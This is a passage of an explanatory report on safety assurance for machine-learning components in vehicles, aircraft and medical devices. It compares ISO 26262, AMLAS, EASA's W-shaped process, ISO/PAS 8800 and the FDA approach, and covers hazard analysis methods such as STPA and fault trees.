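# Assuring machine-learning components in safety-critical systems, from hazard analysis to suspension and replacement

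## What is a learned component, and why do ordinary safety methods fit it badly?

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from a model trained on data. Cars, aircraft and medical devices contain such components, mostly for tasks that programmers have not managed to write as rules, such as finding a pedestrian in a video frame. Safety assurance means finding out how a system could hurt someone, making that less likely, and producing evidence that the remaining risk is low enough. Engineers have had decades to work out how to do this for the conventional parts of these machines. The established methods for software assume that people first decided exactly what the program should do and then wrote it line by line, and neither assumption fully holds for a trained model.

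### From camera to brakes

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses a car that reads road signs as its worked example. A camera sends frames to a pre-processing step, which evens out the light, removes sensor noise and resizes the image. The object detector, which is the learned component, first draws a box around each object in the frame, then labels the contents of each box, for example as "car" or the name of a particular sign. An object database combines these detections with information from other sensors and estimates where each object is heading. A decision component uses the database to command the brakes, accelerator and steering, so braking depends partly on the detector's output even though the detector doesn't control the brakes directly.

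Developers train the detector on examples instead of writing its rules themselves. They collect frames, and people mark the correct boxes and labels on them by hand. This produces a training set of n pairs, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), where each x is a frame and each y is the correct answer for it. Developers assume that some unknown function f gives the correct answer for every possible frame, and they use training to find a function h that comes close to f. In practice, h is usually a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with many adjustable numbers called weights. A loss function measures how far the network's answers are from the labels, and the training program adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss.

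The developers want the detector to generalise, meaning to give right answers on frames that were not in the training set. A single high-definition frame holds 1920 × 1080 × 3 values, over six million, so no collection of frames comes close to covering the possible inputs. The detector will therefore make mistakes. It can miss a stop sign, so the car enters a junction at speed. It can read a sign correctly but put it in the wrong place, so that a sign for the exit lane makes the car stop on the motorway. It can also confuse a 30 mph sign with a 60 mph one.

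### Hazard, risk and integrity level

A hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm. Here the hazard is the car entering the junction at speed, and the missed stop sign is only a possible cause. If a map also records the sign, missing it may have no effect. Paterson and colleagues therefore separate safety from accuracy, and hold that a safety claim about a model is meaningful only for a given system, role in that system and environment.

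ISO 26262, the main international standard for the safety of electronics and software in road vehicles, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. The next four definitions come from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), a free legal text that governs the approval of driverless vehicles. A fault is an abnormal condition in hardware or software that can cause a failure. A failure is the end of an intended behaviour because a fault has taken effect. The operating domain ("operational design domain" in the regulation) is the set of conditions for which engineers designed the system, including places, weather, times of day and types of road. "Unreasonable risk" is more risk than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable service within that domain. A later amendment, *Commission Implementing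 Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), did not change these definitions.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018), the vocabulary of ISO 26262, defines four automotive safety integrity levels, or ASILs, from A (least stringent) to D (most stringent). Engineers assign a level to each hazard by judging how severe the harm could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could happen, and how well the people involved could still avert it. The safety goal that addresses the hazard inherits its level, as does every requirement derived from that goal. Higher levels require more rigorous development. For error handling, for example, the first edition highly recommended independent parallel redundancy at level D, recommended it at C, and made no recommendation for or against it at A and B.

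### The safety case

All of this work ends up in a safety case: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Many safety engineers draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). A goal is a claim. A strategy is the way of splitting a claim into smaller ones. A solution is the evidence at the bottom. Context and assumption boxes hold the conditions under which the claims are supposed to be true. A small tree for the sign detector might run like this:

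- Goal: the detector's errors do not make the car unacceptably dangerous.
  - Context: this model of car, on the roads and in the weather listed in its operating domain.
  - Assumption: a separate check catches a dirty or broken camera.
  - Strategy: argue separately about each hazard that a detector error could cause.
    - Goal: missed stop signs do not send the car into junctions at speed.
      - Solution: results on test images that the developers never saw, and records of test drives with the map switched on.
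    - Goal: misplaced signs do not make the car stop on a motorway.
      - No solution yet. GSN has a mark for this, the "undeveloped" symbol.

The tree makes the gaps easy to find. It also shows how conditional the top claim is. If the car moves to a city with different signs, the context that everything below the claim depends on no longer applies.

In June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted a regulation for driverless systems centred on a safety case, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The drafts rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The regulation is not yet in force. Under a United Nations treaty notice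 (2026), it counts as adopted unless objections stop it within six months of the notice.

### How engineers assure ordinary software

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) reduces the approach of ISO 26262 to the principle that if developers work with enough rigour, the remaining risk from software failure will be acceptably low. The standard prescribes methods, 83 by the paper's count, rather than focusing on measuring the finished program's error rate. It arranges these methods along a V. Engineers work down the left side, refining safety goals into functional requirements, then technical requirements, then software requirements, a design and finally code, and checking each step against the one before. They then work up the right side, testing the units, then the assembled software, then the whole system.

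In a parking brake, for example, the hazard is that the brake locks the wheels at speed, so the safety goal is that it must not engage while the car is moving. The software requirement might be to ignore the button above 5 km/h, which becomes a single if-statement in the code. An assessor can trace the hazard to that line and back, and a reviewer can read the line and notice that somebody typed "less than" instead of "greater than". Testers can also measure how much of the code their tests exercise, for example with branch coverage, which ISO defines as the percentage of branches in the program's control flow that a test executes. An if-statement has two branches, so the testers need one run with the car moving and one with it standing still. A branch that never ran is a definite warning, though full coverage does not prove that the program is correct.

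### Where the chain breaks

A software requirement for a pedestrian detector is hard to write in the same detail because it would have to specify what a pedestrian is. Salay and Czarnecki, who take this problem from earlier work by Spanfelner and colleagues, argue that rules capture such human categories only in part and that the rest needs examples. Partial rules are still useful (a "pedestrian" more than nine feet tall is probably a false alarm), but no list of them completely defines a pedestrian.

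The training data for a learned component are a poor substitute for a specification. A specification covers every input of a certain kind, possibly infinitely many, while a training set covers only the examples in it. Dangerous situations are often rare, so even a representative set may contain few of them. A good fit to the training data also doesn't verify the component, because training is meant to produce that fit.

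In their early and influential *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) point out that a learned component breaks only part of the traceability chain. Engineers can still trace a requirement such as "identify pedestrians" to a hazard, and they can write requirements for the data and check the data against them. But they cannot trace the pedestrian requirement to what implements it.

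Code review works even less well, because a neural network's weights are a very long list of numbers, and a reviewer learns nothing about stop signs by reading them. Salay and Czarnecki note that if the logic were readable, a reviewer could spot a bad rule for recognising pedestrians even without a specification, since everybody knows what pedestrians look like. Salay and colleagues also observe that training twice on the same data can produce two models that behave alike but differ greatly inside, so what an assessor learned about the inside of a model may be worthless after retraining.

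Testers can compute code coverage for a neural network, but they learn almost nothing from it. The program that runs the network performs much the same multiplications and additions on every frame, so processing one photograph of a blank wall may execute nearly all of the code. If testers replaced the trained weights with random numbers, the coverage score would hardly change, although the detector would be useless. This is partly because weights resemble what ISO 26262 calls calibration data much more than they resemble code. The standard defines calibration data as parameter values that developers apply after building the software, and notes that they contain no executable code. Its examples are modest, such as the value for an engine's low idle speed, whereas nearly everything the detector does depends on its weights.

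About 40% of the 34 techniques that ISO 26262 lists for individual software units do not apply to a trained model at all, according to the 2017 analysis. Others apply unchanged, including tests that treat the component as a closed box, and fault injection, where testers break links in the network or change weights at random. The percentage is a rough guide at best, because it counts a rule against reusing variable names as much as a whole method of testing.

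Salay and Czarnecki's later figures are more informative because they weight each method by how strongly the standard recommends it and treat the lack of a specification separately from the lack of interpretability. Without a specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods remain usable. With a specification but no way to interpret the model, 97% of the testing methods remain but only 26% of the verification methods. A pedestrian detector built on a neural network has neither a full specification nor an interpretable model, so it can hardly keep more than about a quarter of the verification methods and half of the testing methods. These figures rest on two researchers' judgements about which methods apply, and they predate the current edition of the software volume, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018), which ISO confirmed in 2024.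 A revision of the standard is under way. Still, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, repeat the complaint that conventional functional safety standards have not dealt with the particular features of machine learning.

All of this assumes that the model is one component among many. Some developers have trained a single network to turn camera images directly into steering commands, which leaves no separate detector to specify or test. In 2017, Salay and colleagues thought that ISO 26262 should not encourage such designs. For high integrity levels, they preferred to add safeguards around the model, such as a second recogniser trained on different data, with a warning when the two disagree.

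### Harm without a fault

Suppose a car's camera is clean, its processor works properly, and its code has no bugs, but the sun is low behind a stop sign. The detector misses the sign and the car drives into the junction. By the definitions above, there was no fault or failure, because every component worked as its makers built it.

ISO 26262 was written for malfunctions, such as a memory error that corrupts the weights, and not for this case. It assumes that the intended function is safe as long as the system carries it out. A companion standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that come from insufficiencies, where the specification left something out or the system, though intact, does not perform well enough. Something in the surroundings, such as the low sun, is then the triggering condition. ISO names machine learning as an area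 where this matters in particular. The EU regulation makes the same distinction. Its "operational safety" category includes missed detections, fog and sunlight, which it describes as hazards "without system faults".

A gap in the training data could be seen as an ordinary development fault. ISO accepts that insufficiencies can be read this way, but says they still need different measures. Salay and colleagues had leaned towards this reading in 2017, arguing that a flawed training set only raises the error rate, and that a wrong output is equally wrong whether a programmer or a training run produced it. That seems right, but engineers can find and remove an ordinary fault, whereas a detector with a known error rate will go on missing some signs however carefully everybody worked. Engineers therefore need to know how often it misses them, under what conditions, and whether the rest of the car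 can cope.

People can also create a hazard when nothing has malfunctioned. A driver who trusts the steering assistance too much may stop watching the road. Salay and colleagues wanted ISO 26262 to widen its definition of a hazard to include such cases, and ISO 21448 now covers both inattentive drivers and foreseeable misuse. Its draft gave less guidance on building the model. Salay and Czarnecki wrote that it addressed performance limits in hazard analysis and vehicle testing but set no requirements for software development. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) addresses insufficient outputs and ordinary errors together.

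An assurance lifecycle for a learned component has to make up for the missing links with other work. Engineers record each hazard in a hazard log and turn it into requirements on the model. They establish the model's lineage, meaning the data, code, settings and earlier models it came from. They test it on verification data withheld from the developers, on edge cases at the limits of the operating domain, and on adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to make it err. Once it is in service, they use run-time monitors and field data to check whether conditions or behaviour have diverged from the assumptions in the safety case. After a serious incident, the operator or a regulator may suspend the component, wholly or for some conditions. Any new version that replaces it needs its own justification. AMLAS, a method by Paterson and colleagues, covers the lifecycle up to deployment.

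## What stages do the main assurance lifecycles prescribe?

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) lists every document that goes into and comes out of each stage, which makes it a good reference point for other assurance lifecycles. Three of those come from regulators and standards bodies: the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) W-shaped process for aviation, ISO's specification for cars (ISO/PAS 8800), and the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) approach to medical devices. All four cover requirements, data, training and testing in roughly the same order, and differ mostly in what happens after release.

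### AMLAS, from scoping to deployment

The University of York published AMLAS in 2021, and Paterson and colleagues set it out in a journal article in 2025. AMLAS has six stages: scoping, requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. These contain 18 numbered activities, and the documents, data sets and models that pass between them carry 36 labels, from A to JJ.

The last activity in every stage is to fill in an argument pattern, which is a safety-case tree with blanks in it. The top goal of the scoping pattern is "{ML component} satisfies its allocated system safety requirements in the defined environment". For the car that reads road signs, the engineers write "the object detection component" in the blank. In the context box for the system description, they enter the name of an actual document, such as "System and architecture report 2.04". The lower branches of this tree lead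 to the patterns for later stages, so the six completed trees form one safety case for the component.

Scoping starts from the safety requirements for the whole system and descriptions of the system, its environment and the component. It produces safety requirements for the component that do not yet mention machine learning. In the stop-sign example, the detector must find any stop sign on the car's path in 95% of frames taken within 80 metres of the sign. It must place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position, and it may report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames.

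The figure for false signs looks lax. At a typical 30 frames a second, it would allow almost 18 false stop signs a minute, which is tolerable only if the decision component brakes after a sign is detected in several frames. The pattern includes a context box for describing the surrounding system because the figure means little without that description. The pattern also explicitly assumes that the wider safety process has identified the right requirements for the component, but AMLAS has no activity for checking this.

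In the requirements stage, engineers translate the component's requirements into terms that a developer can measure on a model. AMLAS requires at least two kinds, performance and robustness. For performance, the example requires a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score, from 0 to 1, combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are right, and how well its boxes overlap the boxes that people drew. For robustness, the score must stay at or above 0.90 across four levels of rain, four of fog, four settings for glare, and three each for ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs. These make 1,728 combinations before the impossible ones are excluded.

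The stage also produces evidence that the translation is sound, from either expert review or a simulation in which the component meets the new requirements and engineers observe how the vehicle behaves. This evidence is a weak point in the example, where one score represents three safety requirements. The safety case needs to show that any detector that breaks one of the three will also score below 0.90, but an average can easily hide such a breach. Paterson and colleagues list the choice of precise metrics for safety requirements among their open questions.

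Next come the data. Engineers write data requirements under four headings:

- Relevance: the data resemble what the component will meet in use.
- Accuracy: the labels and measurements are right.
- Balance: each class has enough examples.
- Completeness: the data cover the conditions in the robustness requirements.

They also write a report justifying these requirements, then produce three separate data sets. The developers train and tune the model on development data and compare candidate models on internal test data, but never see the verification data. A data generation log records how the team collected, processed and augmented the data, and a validation report compares the resulting data with the requirements. In the argument pattern, each of the four headings becomes a claim supported by its own validation results.

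In the example, the images come from a different camera, so the engineers argue that its performance is comparable and its resolution identical. The images also come from Germany, so somebody has to remove the signs that do not exist on British roads. The team merges several wildlife warnings into one class because they are too rare, and adds synthetic images because there is too little heavy rain. Each of these decisions is defensible, but each could also introduce an error into the safety case. The log records these decisions, which cannot be seen from the final accuracy score.

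The learning stage takes the requirements, the development data and the internal test data, and produces a model, its internal test results and a model development log. In the example, the developers choose YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors, and start from the weights of a network previously used in an autonomous truck. They train many candidates and, from those that meet the requirements, pick one that no other candidate beats on both missed signs and false detections. The pattern has separate claims for the type of model, its parameters and the development process, and the development log is the evidence for all three.

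Verification must be independent of development. Its inputs are the model, the safety requirements and the verification data. The data should over-represent difficult but realistic cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light, and need not be balanced or complete. The outputs are the results and a justification of the data. Where possible, engineers add formal verification, a mathematical proof that small changes to an input will not change the output, but the available methods do not scale to many of the networks that industry uses. Besides passing results, the argument needs claims that the verification was independent, that the test data were sufficient, and that the test platform resembled the real one.

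The deployment stage addresses differences between running a model on a developer's computer and running it in a car. Engineers record their assumptions about the hardware, sensors, software libraries and expected inputs, check that the real platform matches them, and then run integration tests. The in-car computer in the example needs a lighter software library, which stores the weights at lower precision. That may make the detector worse, so the engineers repeat the verification on the car's hardware. They must repeat the whole stage for every update.

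Engineers can return to earlier stages of the sequence. If verification shows that the detector fails in thick fog, for example, they may revise the robustness requirement, collect more foggy images and train again.

### EASA's W-shaped process

EASA starts from the V-shaped lifecycle of ordinary development. A diagram in the *MLEAP Final Report*, by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, divides the V with a dashed line. Above the line, at the level of the whole system, the usual methods for aircraft systems continue to apply. Below it, where the learned component is developed, the V becomes a W.

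On the first descent of the W, the developers manage the data, plan the learning process and train the model. On the climb to the middle peak, they verify the learning process. On the second descent, they turn the trained model into an inference model, the version that will run on the target hardware. On the final climb, they verify the inference model, integrate it, and independently check the data and the learning. They then cross the dashed line again to test the system against its requirements.

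The middle peak is the useful part because it requires an applicant to show separately that training produced a good model and that the model was still good after being converted to run on an aircraft. These two claims are easily confused. AMLAS covers the same conversion within its deployment stage.

The W is part of a larger framework in EASA's concept paper on machine learning (Issue 2, March 2024), which also covers safety assessment, information security, human factors and ethics. How much of the framework an applicant has to satisfy depends on the risk and on how the system shares work with people. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, describes four levels. Level 0 systems gather and analyse information without any link to a decision. Level 1 systems assist a person. Level 2 systems make decisions or act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with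 little or no intervention in real time. The same logic applies to engineers' tools, which may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies everything they produce.

MLEAP was a two-year research project on how applicants might carry out the steps of the W-shaped process. Airbus Protect and two French partners, LNE and Numalis, ran it for EASA and reported in May 2024. They worked with three cases: transcribing air traffic control speech with at most 10% of words wrong, finding damage on aircraft surfaces with 95% accuracy, and using a neural network in place of the lookup tables in a drone collision-avoidance system.

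Galibert and colleagues identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether a data set is complete and representative, but no method they tried could isolate even a subset of them. Their tests on speech data gave no helpful results. They still found the methods useful for organising an assessment, but concluded that experts have to interpret the results. They also reviewed generalisation bounds, which are mathematical limits on how much worse a model can do on new data than in training. Some of these bounds correlate negatively with actual generalisation, so a model with a better bound may generalise worse. The W therefore gives an applicant a clear list of steps, but nobody yet has a dependable way to show that some of them are complete.

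### Aviation's unfinished rules

EASA wrote the concept paper to show applicants what to expect. The paper is not law, but EASA can refer to it in individual certification projects until formal rules exist. Those rules are coming in two parts.

EASA published the first, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA presents it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It contains general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Public comments closed in March 2026. EASA had not yet responded to them as of 10 September, as Ryan reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026).

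The second proposal is meant to incorporate the general framework into the rules for particular areas of aviation. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that EASA planned to issue it in 2026, and in September 2026 Ryan still described it as forthcoming. Based on the latest public information, an applicant in December 2026 has one proposal awaiting answers, another that has not been issued, and no final AI rules to certify against.

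The industry standard that should supply much of the practical detail is also late, or at least unconfirmed. The European aviation standards body EUROCAE and its American counterpart in this work, SAE International, set up a joint committee in 2019. Their document, ED-324/ARP6983, covers the development and assurance of aircraft systems that contain machine learning. EASA intends to draw on it for its accepted ways of showing compliance.

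EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) opened the draft for comment on 1 August 2025 and closed in mid-September. The committee's slides from that August, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The annual report that EUROCAE (2026) posted in June 2026 lists ED-324 among almost 150 standards under development, but it covers 2025, so it doesn't show whether the committee met its target. EASA's overview of its AI work for the September conference does not mention the standard. Unless EUROCAE or SAE confirms publication, it is safer to treat ED-324 as a draft.

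### Cars: ISO/PAS 8800

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024 as a publicly available specification (PAS), which is more provisional than a full ISO standard. It builds on the two standards for vehicle hazards, ISO 26262 for malfunctions and ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies. Engineers first use those two standards to work out what the AI system must do for the vehicle to be safe, then follow ISO/PAS 8800 from that point.

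The specification's safety lifecycle resembles that of AMLAS, and Paterson and colleagues list the specification among the industry guidance that AMLAS supported. Engineers refine the safety requirements, choose a type of model and an architecture, prepare the data, develop the system, and then verify and validate it. They analyse how errors could arise and what would contain them, and they combine the evidence in an assurance argument. Data sets have their own lifecycle of requirements, design, verification, validation and maintenance. The specification also covers confidence in the software tools that developers use to build and train models, which AMLAS gives much less attention.

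The larger difference comes after release, which ISO/PAS 8800 covers in a separate clause on measures during operation. Before release, the manufacturer has to plan how it will keep the assurance argument valid. Once the cars are on the road, it collects field data, evaluates whether the risk is still acceptable, and acts if it is not, for example by limiting a function or updating the model.

Suppose that electric scooters become common in a city two years after a car goes on sale, and that the car's pedestrian detector often misses their riders. The car has not changed and the original test results are still correct, but they no longer support the claim that the detector is good enough for that city. The specification requires the manufacturer to look for such changes and reopen the argument when it finds one. It leaves it to law and the manufacturer's organisation to determine who can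 order the cars off the road.

### Medical devices: the FDA's whole-life approach

The FDA organises its approach around what a manufacturer must show a reviewer, and then keep true, over what the agency calls the total product life cycle. Its January 2025 draft guidance lists the contents of an application for a device that uses AI.

Under the draft, the manufacturer of software that flags suspected strokes on brain scans describes the device, its users and its place in the hospital's routine. The manufacturer also supplies a risk assessment and explains how it built the model, where the training and test data came from, and how it kept them separate. It reports the device's performance both overall and in subgroups of patients, because a good average can hide poor results for older people or for scans from one make of machine. The draft also covers cybersecurity, what the manufacturer should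 tell users, and plans for monitoring performance after sale.

These are recommendations. The binding duties come mostly from rules that apply to medical devices in general, with or without AI. Manufacturers must run a quality management system and report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they happened again. Such reports are poorly suited to detecting a gradual decline in a learned component. If the stroke software starts to miss a few more cases each month after a hospital replaces its scanner, each miss may look like an ordinary diagnostic error, and nobody may think to report it. A monitoring plan that compares the software's output with later diagnoses is more likely to reveal the trend.

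The FDA has gone further than the others on replacement. It can authorise a plan for future changes to the model when it authorises the device, so the manufacturer does not have to apply again for each change within the plan.

### The lifecycles side by side

In the table, "detailed" means the lifecycle contains specific activities or documents for the task. "Thin" means it includes the task but leaves most of the method open. "Absent" means it doesn't include the task, whether or not other rules cover it.

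| | AMLAS | EASA's W-shaped process and related guidance | ISO/PAS 8800 | FDA approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard record | Thin: system hazards and requirements are inputs | Detailed, in a separate safety assessment | Thin: relies on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for vehicle hazards | Detailed: risk assessment and risk management file |
| Lineage | Detailed: data generation log, model development log | Detailed: data management, learning management, configuration control | Detailed, especially for data sets | Detailed: data sources, separation of test data, model development |
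| Testing | Detailed: internal, independent and integration tests | Detailed: separate checks of the trained model and the inference model | Detailed: verification, validation and safety analysis | Detailed: includes results by patient subgroup |
| Monitoring | Thin: names the tasks but has no procedure | Thin: expects detection of drift, degradation and incidents | Detailed: field data and renewed risk evaluation | Thin: recommends a plan; general rules require incident reports |
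| Suspension | Absent, apart from automatic fallback during use | Absent: general aviation law applies | Thin: measures to reduce risk in the field | Absent from the AI guidance: general recall rules apply |
| Replacement | Thin: repeat the deployment stage | Thin: change management | Thin: renew the assurance argument | Detailed: pre-approved change plans |

The rows for lineage and testing are nearly uniform, while the row for suspension is nearly empty. This is partly because withdrawing a product requires legal authority, which aviation and medical regulators already have for every kind of product. But engineers can't tell from that general authority what evidence should trigger its use on a learned component, or what evidence should end the suspension.

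AMLAS is often criticized for being mainly about development time, and its structure supports the criticism. Five of its six stages finish before anyone installs the component. The four activities of the deployment stage are recording assumptions, validating the platform, testing the integration and filling in the deployment pattern, and none of them consists of building or running a monitor. The pattern does include a claim that a process in service will manage any violated assumptions, but it provides only the log of assumptions as context for that claim, with no slot for evidence as there is for the claims about the platform and the integration tests.

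The journal version partly answers the criticism. Paterson and colleagues distinguish online monitoring, which checks the component against its requirements while it runs and can switch to another component or mode, from offline monitoring, which looks for wider changes that make the requirements themselves unsuitable. In their real example of offline monitoring, a hazard that the designers had not identified was discovered after an AI system that supports prostate cancer diagnosis went into clinical use. The system could correctly classify a sample as cancerous but mark too little of the tissue on its map. The team therefore returned to the hazard analysis at the start of AMLAS.

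AMLAS addresses operation by requiring assumptions to be logged, which gives a monitoring team something definite to check, but it offers much less guidance on how to check them. The journal article lists monitoring mechanisms among the open questions and continuous assurance among the plans for future work. It also argues that many duties in service belong to the whole system, for which York has a companion method called SACE. That division is reasonable, but a company that adopts AMLAS alone will have a careful safety case at release and no procedure for keeping it valid.

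EASA's guidance deserves some of the same criticism, because its W-shaped process ends with the verified system. In its September 2026 paper, EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect and manage degraded performance, changes in the data, misuse and unexpected behaviour. These are good questions, but EASA leaves the answers to the applicants.

### Learning by trial and error

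AMLAS applies mainly to offline supervised learning, in which people label the examples and training ends before the component enters service. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions, observes the results and receives numerical rewards. Over many attempts, it learns to choose the actions that bring the most reward. Because the agent does not learn from labelled examples, much of the AMLAS data stage does not apply.

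Imrie and colleagues adapted AMLAS under the name AMLAS-RL. Their example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal before its energy runs out, avoid an obstacle, and spend no more than 20 time steps in zones that could damage its cargo. The scoping stage is unchanged. The requirements stage normally involves translating the system's requirements into measures for the model, but here the agent controls the whole vehicle, so the system and the model have the same requirements. If the agent controlled only the steering, more translation would be necessary.

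The engineers have to identify which requirements conflict with the goal. For example, the shortest route may run through a damaging zone, and an agent rewarded only for arriving will take it. The engineers can subtract a penalty from the reward for time spent in the zone, or measure such violations separately and train the agent to keep them below a limit.

The data stage changes most. It produces three plans instead of three data sets: one for training, one for internal tests and one for verification, which an independent team writes. The four data properties remain, but their meanings change. Accuracy means that the simulator reproduces real-world physics, completeness means that it covers the operating environment, and relevance means that the simulated inputs match those of the real sensors. Balance means that the training plan makes the agent explore widely enough and return to situations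 when necessary. In the deployment stage, the engineers run the agent through operational scenarios and log erroneous behaviour.

The example is a small demonstration, and the vehicle only has to complete 60% of its missions. But it does show that AMLAS can keep its structure when the learning technique changes. Ordinary AMLAS has also been applied to reinforcement learning. Paterson and colleagues describe how another team used it on the AI Clinician, which recommends fluids and drugs for patients with sepsis. The hardest work came at the beginning, when clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to agree on what counts as unsafe treatment.

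Aviation is moving more slowly on this. In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed a third issue of its concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason with explicit rules and facts) and Level 3 automation. It took comments until 12 August. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists a target date of June 2027 for an analysis of the gaps that reinforcement learning would leave in ED-324, the industry standard.

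### Generative models

Generative models, such as large language models, fall outside most of this work. Paterson and colleagues state in a footnote that AMLAS is primarily for traditional components such as image classifiers. EASA's 2024 concept paper leaves language models for later treatment. The announcement of the proposed third issue does not name them among its additions, although EASA describes that issue as the last in its current plan. The agency's AI conference in September 2026 listed language models as a research topic. The FDA has not excluded generative models from its whole-life approach, and in November 2024 it asked an advisory committee how that approach should work for generative devices.

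The difficulty starts at the requirements stage, well before deployment. A stop-sign detector has a right answer for every frame, so engineers can set a required score and test against it. If a pilot asks a language model to summarise the options after an engine problem, many different summaries would be acceptable, but a fluent one that omits the nearest usable runway could be dangerous. The requirements would need a measure that reliably distinguishes acceptable summaries from dangerous ones.

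The data stage is harder still, because a manufacturer that buys a language model usually cannot show what text it was trained on, let alone that the text was relevant, accurate, balanced and complete for use in a cockpit. The AMLAS stop-sign example has a milder form of this problem. Its developers start from the weights of a truck's network and justify the choice by the similarity of the driving scenes. A manufacturer cannot make that argument for a model trained on a large part of the internet.

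## How is a hazard turned into a requirement on the model and recorded?

Another team derives the safety requirements that AMLAS starts from. That team has to find the hazards, work out how the learned component could contribute to each, and set a limit on that contribution. Engineers usually combine several methods for finding hazards because each can miss hazards that others find.

### Finding the hazards

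ISO 26262 prescribes hazard analysis and risk assessment, in which engineers take one malfunction at a time and consider it in many driving situations. Suppose the sign detector reports a stop sign that isn't there and the car brakes hard. This would do little harm in an empty car park, but on a motorway with a lorry close behind, the engineers might rate severity as S3 (possibly fatal), exposure as E4 (a common situation) and controllability as C2 (most drivers behind could avoid a crash). The standard's lookup table in effect adds these numbers to give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. This case totals 9, so it gets ASIL C. If the engineers judged the lorry driver less likely to avoid a crash (C3), it would get ASIL D.

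The ratings take judgement, and there are many of them. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compiles 3,000 assessments from industrial projects, all concerning one malfunction, a powertrain that drives the wheels when it should not. Nine language models, including GPT-5.5, identified the people at risk almost perfectly, but the best of them scored only 0.261 out of 1 on integrity levels, by a measure that weights rare levels as heavily as common ones. When asked to write out their reasoning, the models wrongly rated 41.0% of level A to C cases as needing no integrity level, up from 14.9%. Newer models may do better, but a team that uses a language model to draft hazards should still check the ratings by hand.

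This kind of assessment tends to miss harm that occurs without a malfunction, and it reveals little about causes. For example, it can establish that needless braking on a motorway is serious, but not that certain advertising boards trigger it.

Failure modes and effects analysis starts with a component and works forwards. For the sign detector, engineers would list the ways it can fail (it misses a sign, reports one that isn't there, mislabels one or puts one in the wrong place) and follow each to its effect on the car. A fault tree works backwards from the hazard to combinations of causes, joined by AND and OR gates. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) used a fault tree for a self-parking car that uses a neural network to detect obstacles. They traced a collision with a pedestrian back to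 poor detection or late braking, and traced those to rain, fog, snow, light, the angle of the sun, wet ground and the car's speed.

They then gave each condition measurable bands, such as visibility under 60 metres for the thickest fog, and used simulated runs to refine the limits of the operating domain automatically. Some of the refined rules look wrong. For a low sun, one rule keeps the car inside its domain when its lights produce up to about 60 lux but puts it outside when they are brighter. That may only reflect which runs the simulator happened to generate, so an engineer would have to review such a rule before anyone relied on it.

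Both methods work best when parts fail independently. If an accident requires both a camera and a lidar (a laser scanner) to miss a pedestrian, an analyst may multiply two small probabilities at the AND gate, even though the same fog can blind both sensors. Both methods also tend to miss accidents in which every part worked as intended.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed, covers accidents of that kind as well as those that start with a failure. Engineers name the losses they want to prevent, draw the system as a set of control loops, and examine every command in the loops. The STPA handbook, quoted in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), lists four ways in which a command can be unsafe:

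- The controller does not give it when it is needed.
- The controller gives it when it causes a hazard.
- It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It lasts too long or stops too soon.

The engineers then ask why each unsafe command might occur and write requirements to prevent it. *UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to a learned system that drives a car on motorways, with a driver who must be ready to take over when asked. In one unsafe case, the car leaves its operating domain without prompting the driver. This can happen even if nothing is broken, because the monitor may react slowly to a sudden change, the message may arrive late, the threshold may be wrong, or the driver may not notice the prompt at speed. The engineers write a separate requirement for each cause.

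Ordinary STPA treats a trained model as a single box and looks only at the system in operation, so it can overlook mistakes in the data and the training. Kou and colleagues therefore apply the same questions to the developers' work. The unsafe actions they list include leaving the glare at tunnel entrances out of the training scenes and incompletely mapping temporary speed limits in roadworks. They rate their extended method above the alternatives, but this is only their own judgement, because they did not have separate teams try the methods on the same car. STPA, which *RL-STPA* (2026) describes as a worst-case analysis, also gives no probabilities, so engineers need another method to decide how often a detector may err.

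ISO 21448 adds a search for triggering conditions, the circumstances that turn a weakness of an intact system into dangerous behaviour. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, take the case of a pedestrian about to step out between two parked cars:

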